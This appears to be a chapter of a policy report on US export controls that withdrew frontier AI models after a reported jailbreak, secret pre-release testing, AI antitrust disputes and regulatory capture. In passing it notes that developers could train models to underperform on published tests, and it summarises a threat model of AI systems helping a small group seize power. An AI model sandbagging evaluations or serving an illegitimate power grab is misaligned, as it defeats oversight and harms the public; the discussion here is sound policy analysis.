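OpenAI accepted a restriction without receiving an order. On 26 June it began a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol for a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement without naming it. The company had shown the government what the model could do and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. It called the limit a short-term step and expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

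### Two accounts of the danger

An administration official told Axios that another company had found a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The government had tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release, and then sent the letter. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

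The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its product on sale over safety. His remarks appear in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Anthropic replied on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence and that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. After examining Amazon's report with the company and the government for two weeks, Anthropic said Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had not mentioned this code in its first statement. But it said every model it tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

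Those tests were Anthropic's own, and the company had reason to play down the danger. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts did not share the government's alarm. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, but he referred questions about that evaluation to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

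Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The classifier addressed the complaint about safeguards but did not make the government's computers more secure. The government may have finished securing them within 18 days, or that work may have been less important than the official suggested.

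A third explanation is that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this explanation rests on a single source, and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

Hoefer identifies a disagreement about standards that underlies the dispute over facts. One standard would allow a government to restrict a model only if the model adds substantially to what attackers can already do. By that standard, Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence, since no American order could withdraw Kimi K2.7. The other would allow restrictions on any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. This would cover far more models, but officials could act before the ability spread further, without waiting for proof of added danger. It is also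 easier to apply, because nobody has to survey every rival model first. The Commerce Department did not say which standard it was using.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Kessler said such a letter also does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

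BIS has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Anthropic letter was unprecedented in covering every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown lists its two legal grounds: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for a letter that also bars people such as lawyers in Canada.

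Commerce relied on the concept of a deemed export to apply the order to foreigners inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technical drawings to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to India, unless the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States. A deemed export occurs only when a company releases "technology" or source code (the instructions that programmers write), so the order's validity depended partly on whether a chatbot's answer releases either.

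Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found the legal framework "facially plausible". He distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control. Of these, model weights fit the law best, but a hosted model's weights never reach its users, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some who are needed to repair the safeguards.

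The government might instead be claiming control over the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might count. But this would justify barring all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which was the point in dispute. Finally, the government might be claiming control over any use of the model, but Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely is an export.

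*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, is more sceptical. It draws on the wording of Commerce's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, after Rozenshtein wrote. The letter named the two models but no dangerous answers or controlled items that those answers might help to build, which weakens the theory based on answers.

The essay also argues that a Fable user sees only the model's replies, never its weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. With ordinary software, showing source code to a foreigner can be a deemed export, but giving the same person object code, the version a computer runs, is not. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the law does not treat that possibility as a release. Commerce might argue that distillation lets users copy a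 model through its answers, but distillation is also a laborious reconstruction.

BIS's past advice also suggests that it lacks the power to decide who uses a hosted model. In three opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown says are still on the agency's website, BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the supplier hands over no technology or source code. The pending Remote Access Security Act suggests the same limit on BIS's power. When BIS restricted chip rentals in November, it could at least base the restriction on chips that had been shipped abroad, but with a hosted model, only the answers leave the developer's servers.

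The Treasury already uses sanctions law to bar some cloud services to Russia, so sanctions may be a better basis for controlling access. But the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both see a fairly good case for controlling foreign employees' access to weights, and both doubt that ordinary use of a hosted model is an export. The order's effect on the public depended on the weaker claim, that such use is an export.

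Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It said it had built its platform on Fable 5 and had a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported, and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling on the order is publicly known. A judge might now find the case moot, which would leave the government free to try the same method again.

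### Why nationality is hard to check

Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of receiving the letter, which would be impossible with an open-weight model. But customers had no time to prepare. Those whose software automatically used Anthropic's newest model could lose a service overnight, even if all their staff were American.

Restricting access by nationality is much harder than restricting access as a whole. An internet address may indicate which country a user is in, but not whether a student in Boston is American or French. Anthropic would have needed users' passports or immigration papers to find out.

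Business customers complicate this because many connect their own software to the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. If a bank's internal assistant uses Fable 5, Anthropic knows the bank but not the employee asking the question. The bank would have to check its own staff, contractors and foreign branches, and find any other tools that use the model in the background. National Law Review advised companies in June to make such an inventory.

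Lutnick's second letter avoided most of these checks by approving named organisations together with their foreign staff. A list is much easier to enforce than a rule about nationality, but officials must decide which organisations deserve access, and any they leave out may never learn why.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to withdraw Fable from Americans too, and chose export law because Anthropic could comply only by switching the model off. The official's remark about first asking Anthropic to pause the release supports this reading. If so, the government used a foreign trade law to recall a product at home.

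### Favouritism and private letters

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying these measures "slim".

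Hegseth welcomed the June export order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The evidence of favouritism is mixed. Officials say they first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, and they asked OpenAI for something similar two weeks later. OpenAI could also comply more easily, because it had not yet released its model to the public and had no users to cut off.

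Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated the two companies alike, and a developer cannot know in advance what would get its model banned. Just Security suggests that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models carry the same risk. Mayer Brown points to an existing category in the export rules that BIS could use to publish technical criteria for all developers.

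Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but believes a statute should govern this through a fair and transparent process. Such a licensing law would let a company know what test it had to pass and appeal if it failed. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases, but he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

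### How voluntary is the framework?

The White House finished the framework for pre-release testing by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. At a meeting on 4 August, officials told a handful of companies that the administration would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

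If the tests were public, developers could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. These are reasons to keep the tests secret, but they do not apply to the procedure or to what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

As publicly outlined in the executive order, a developer voluntarily submits a model, the NSA determines whether it is covered, and the government may examine it for up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that 30 days could be too short to find every risk, and that the framework will have gaps if major developers don't take part.

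No major American developer is publicly known to have refused to take part, but the government has not published a list of participants. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier agreements with it. Meta was not among the five. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Companies that the White House did not brief in August may stay out because they do not know what they would be agreeing to.

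Refusing a voluntary test could also be risky. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer ignores the order's procedure, and said the industry now knew this. A developer that refuses may therefore receive a compulsory letter. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime".

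The known refusals concern Britain. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June. In September, however, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute could test them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model to the institute. Washington's influence over access thus extends to an ally's safety testers, who depend on developers' cooperation.

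The White House Accord that six companies signed in September does not specify what would justify government intervention or which powers officials could use, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that, since signing, the companies have agreed to appoint an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to hold a first meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

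## Do these controls curb concentrated power or add to it?

A company that supplies models, cloud computing or chips can decide who builds on its product, at what price and on what terms. If the model supplier in the hiring example doubled its prices, banned recruitment uses or closed the software firm's account, the firm would have to find another model and retest its tool. The supplier would have an extra reason to take such steps if it sold a competing hiring tool.

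Competition authorities often measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, *s*:

*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

A monopoly scores 10,000 on this scale, known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines. Based on the 2026 market shares given earlier, the chip foundry market scores at least 5,300 and the cloud infrastructure market scores between 1,300 and 1,400. But the index does not measure how hard it is for customers to leave a supplier, or whether the supplier also competes with them.

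### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, Shah and Kalia reported. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor with models and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that this date gave the longest notice the contract allowed.

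OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. But OpenAI also sells a rival coding tool, Codex. The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into a means of competing. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, but Cursor would have lost its contractual right to newer models such as Astra.

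The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement tightens limits on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, possibly to prevent distillation. The companies did not disclose the financial terms. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, but neither company has confirmed either motive.

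SpaceX could negotiate because it had something to offer. A start-up with one product and no data centres would have had much less bargaining power, although Anysphere had already reduced its dependence by building a coding model on open weights.

American antitrust law would probably have done little for Cursor, because companies may generally choose whom they deal with. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court held a ski company liable for ending a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. In *Trinko* (2004), it described that case as at or near the outer limit of liability. A plaintiff would also have to show that OpenAI has, or is close to having, a monopoly. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), calls competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and sees bigger risks in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal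 Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain its employees. UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* reports that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the platform, where they had shared at least 3 million models.

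Nvidia would then both make the leading AI chips and own the main place where developers find open models. It could favour its own chips without excluding anyone, for instance by making them the default or giving prominence to models that run best on them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the platform will stay open to other companies' chips and clouds and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. But rivals could hardly enforce that promise unless a competition authority made it a condition of the sale.

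The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Its broader investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, also covers the company's investments and whether it has pressured customers. The investigation may not lead to any action. The deal was still pending in mid-November, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). Huang resigned that month, but Nvidia has since reinstated him.

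Hugging Face does not make chips, so the purchase would not directly increase Nvidia's share of the chip market. Such a deal can still be unlawful under EU law. On 9 September 2026, the EU's General Court upheld a ban on a hotel-booking platform's purchase of a flight-booking agency, according to National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026). The purchase would have added less than 1% to the platform's market share, but the court accepted that it would entrench the platform's dominant position. An authority would need similar evidence that buying Hugging Face would entrench Nvidia's dominance. In December 2024, the European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI chips, after finding that customers would still have alternatives.

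### When a cloud company invests in its customer

In January 2025 FTC staff published a study of three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total in return for rights to a share of revenue or profits and, in some cases, exclusive rights and a say in the developer's decisions.

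The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. If a cloud company invests $4 billion on condition that $3 billion comes back as cloud fees, the developer has only $1 billion to spend elsewhere. Moving to another cloud then becomes expensive, even if a rival offers better prices. The cloud companies could also see confidential technical and financial information that suppliers to other developers would not have, and this information could help Microsoft, Amazon and Google with their own models.

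Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted to publish the report but objected to a section on how the partnerships might affect competition. He and his colleague Melissa Holyoak argued that a quick study of three deals could not support such speculation, according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*. Their objection does not affect the staff's description of the contracts, which the staff had obtained from the companies by compulsory order.

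Some of those terms changed in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, which left OpenAI freer to choose additional suppliers, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined all three partnerships and found that none qualified for a full merger investigation. It concluded that Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it. A separate CMA inquiry found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the UK cloud market, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier each year. It recommended considering both companies for strategic market status, which would let the CMA impose rules on their conduct.

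In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the EU's rules for digital gatekeepers, and aimed to finish within a year. Authorities in the United States, the EU and the UK are also examining AI bundling, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). Bundling is when a software company sells an AI assistant together with a product that customers already need, which makes it harder for rival assistants to win those customers.

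### Separation, equal terms and interoperability

Antitrust cases can take years, and the supplier usually keeps its position in the meantime. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman therefore want governments to shape the market in advance, using tools largely taken from the regulation of railways, telephone networks and electricity. They divide the AI supply chain into chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that parts of this chain are highly concentrated, partly for technological reasons. Their 2023 policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, warns that monopolies at these layers can hold back innovation, harm users and threaten national security.

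The strictest tool is separation, which bars a company from operating in two layers. If Amazon had to choose between renting out computing power and developing models, it would no longer have a reason to favour its own models. But separation would break up combinations that work well. Google designs chips, runs data centres and develops models, and each team can adapt its work to the others'.

Under a duty to offer equal terms, Amazon could keep both its cloud and AI model businesses but would have to treat Anthropic and its own model developers alike. A regulator would need to look at Amazon's internal accounts, because a company can charge its own teams any price it likes. When chips are scarce, the regulator would also have to check who gets them first. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, proposes "compute neutrality" through limits on supplier deals, closer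 scrutiny of mergers and, as a last resort, a nationalised supply.

Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch cloud companies. The EU's Data Act bars cloud companies from charging customers for switching after 12 January 2027. But a developer may still have to rewrite software that it built for one company's services or chips. Much AI software relies on Nvidia's CUDA programming platform, for example, and adapting it to another company's chips may take months.

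American courts have recently preferred the milder tools. In April 2025 a judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, and the Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its ad exchange. She refused in September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Google must instead connect its tools to an open standard, let publishers export their data and stop favouring its own products in bidding. A monitor and a technical committee will supervise the company for six years. The ruling does not apply to AI, but it suggests that a court might also be reluctant to separate a cloud company from its model business.

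### Public computing power

A government can also weaken private suppliers' hold on computing power by providing some itself. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. A federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but so far it has mostly been a pilot that depends partly on donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. By late 2025 the pilot had supported more than 600 research projects.

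The EU had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories" by October 2025. These combine supercomputers with support for start-ups and researchers, and the EU and its member states expect to spend €10 billion on them between 2021 and 2027. The EU also plans much larger "gigafactories".

| System | Public or private | Cost | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK (2025) | Public | £225 million | 5,448 |
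| JUPITER, Germany (2025) | Public | €500 million | About 24,000 |
| EU gigafactories (planned) | Public and private | €20 billion fund for up to five | About 100,000 each |
| xAI's Colossus, United States (2025) | Private | Several billion dollars | About 200,000 |

The JUPITER supercomputer could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 12 days if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed. But hundreds of research groups share it, for climate models and physics as well as AI, and none of them could use all of it for that long.

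The funding gap is even wider. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Clubic. A little over two months of those payments would cover the six-year budget that the task force proposed for NAIRR. With that budget, public computing cannot compete with private developers at the frontier. It can still help universities train smaller models and check companies' safety claims, work that customers may not pay for.

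### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now called regulatory capture. Regulators' dependence on the industry, which Anderljung and colleagues warn of, can lead to capture even without bribery.

Rules can help large firms even when nobody intends it, because part of the cost of compliance is the same for every firm. If safety reports, tests and security cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million.

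There is some evidence from privacy law that regulation can increase market concentration. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

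A licence can do more damage because it can keep new firms out altogether. Between 1950 and 1974, the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications to start new scheduled airlines and approved none. Applicants had to show that the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could object. Safety certification was separate, and many new airlines obtained it after Congress abolished most of the economic controls in 1978. A licence for AI training would be less likely to protect incumbents if it depended only on published safety criteria, not on whether the market needs another developer.

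Size thresholds are the simplest protection for small firms. California's $500 million revenue test and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed $1 billion spending test would exempt most start-ups. But a firm just above the threshold would have a much heavier burden than one just below it, which could discourage growth or encourage a sale to a larger company. Duties that increase gradually with firm size would reduce this problem.

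Independent auditors can make officials less dependent on what developers tell them, but they can also gain too much power themselves. Four accounting firms audit nearly all large American listed companies. If AI auditing became similarly concentrated, a few firms would have great influence over who may release a model. Auditors would be more independent of developers if the regulator assigned them and paid them from a common fund.

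### An antitrust waiver for slowing down

A sharp dispute over whether AI rules would protect incumbents began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. He wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", so that rivals could coordinate without breaking antitrust law. Ferguson replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that AI companies were asking for protection from new competitors.

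FTC chair Ferguson was suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions but stressed that this was his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, also opposed letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. Even Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety and had already been working together for several weeks.

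Much depends on what the companies discuss. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could probably legally warn Google about a new way to get round a model's safeguards. Google could then fix the flaw, and the two companies would still compete on price and quality.

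An agreement about the pace of development is riskier. If three developers promised each other not to release a better model before March, customers would have less choice until then, much as if the companies had agreed to limit production. Mondaq notes that each developer may slow down on its own, but a coordinated slowdown could raise greater concerns. The companies' request may also be broader than Amodei's wording suggests, because Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

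The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September, and Stanley Woodward, who then headed its antitrust work, offered to meet any developer with a concern. A company can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. But such guidance mainly covers when the agencies themselves will not sue. Mondaq points out that private plaintiffs could still sue, and they can win three times their losses. One lawsuit already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress, according to Legal 500.

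In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 also allows rival companies to make voluntary agreements under government supervision, and gives those that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used the Act during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It might apply to AI if officials judged that the danger threatened national defence, but using it to slow AI development would be new and probably contested.

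A statute that set the pace directly would avoid most of the problem. Under Amodei's later proposal for a 60- to 90-day wait, developers would obey the same law without having to agree on anything with their rivals. Congress would also have to decide openly how much competition to give up for safety. Incumbents might still lobby for terms that suit them, but a small developer could oppose those terms in public, which it could not do if its largest competitors agreed on them in private.

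### Giving the power to officials

Upstream controls also give officials power over a technology that much of the economy may come to depend on. The order that shut down Anthropic's two models in June 2026 showed how quickly a government can use such power without published criteria.

A government may also have its own interests. The United States has claimed 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China, so each licence it grants can bring in money. The Justice Department is investigating Nvidia while President Trump, who has disclosed owning Nvidia stock, regularly appears with its chief executive. NDTV reports no sign that he has intervened in the investigation, but conflicts of interest are harder to rule out when a rule depends on officials' discretion.

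The most serious fear is that a government would restrict everyone else's access to powerful AI and keep its own. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders who break the law normally need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced these people might obey whoever controlled the systems. Davidson and colleagues warn against giving any small group exclusive access to the strongest systems, and would prefer that several institutions share access so that each can check the others.

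This is a reason to limit how officials use upstream controls, but it does not show that leaving the decisions to companies is safer. A company's leaders could also misuse exclusive access, and voters cannot remove them.

Published criteria would make favouritism easier to detect. A right to appeal helps only if appeals are fast. The restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and most lawsuits take longer than that to reach a first hearing. A law could require officials to defend an emergency order before a judge within a few days, or it could make the order expire automatically. It could also forbid the agency that grants licences from buying AI systems, so that the agency could not use a licence to bargain for better terms.

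### When competition and safety conflict

Competition and safety policy sometimes favour the same rule. Separating cloud companies from model developers would help competition and make the cloud companies more trustworthy as monitors under a scheme like Egan and Heim's, because they would no longer be reporting on their own rivals. Rules that make it easier to switch suppliers help safety as well as competition, because a bank, for example, can drop a model as soon as someone finds a serious flaw in it.

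But an equal-terms duty could conflict with safety. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to organisations it trusts, and a strict duty to serve all customers alike would forbid that. A law could let a supplier refuse a customer on safety grounds if the supplier published those grounds and applied them to everyone. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to show in the Cursor case that it would treat any other customer with SpaceX's record the same way. A regulator could compare OpenAI's decisions but would have to protect details that might help an attacker.

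The number of developers is a more basic source of conflict. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can work faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. The danger also rises when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is more tempted to cut corners.

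The model assumes that the first team to succeed wins everything and that its precautions determine whether disaster follows. In an ordinary market, several firms can survive, and customers who care about reliability can reward the careful ones. Competition is therefore more likely to improve safety where customers themselves suffer from the faults, as with a hiring tool that makes errors. It does much less to reduce risks that fall mainly on outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face, because customers have little reason to pay more for an AI model whose developer isolates its tests properly.
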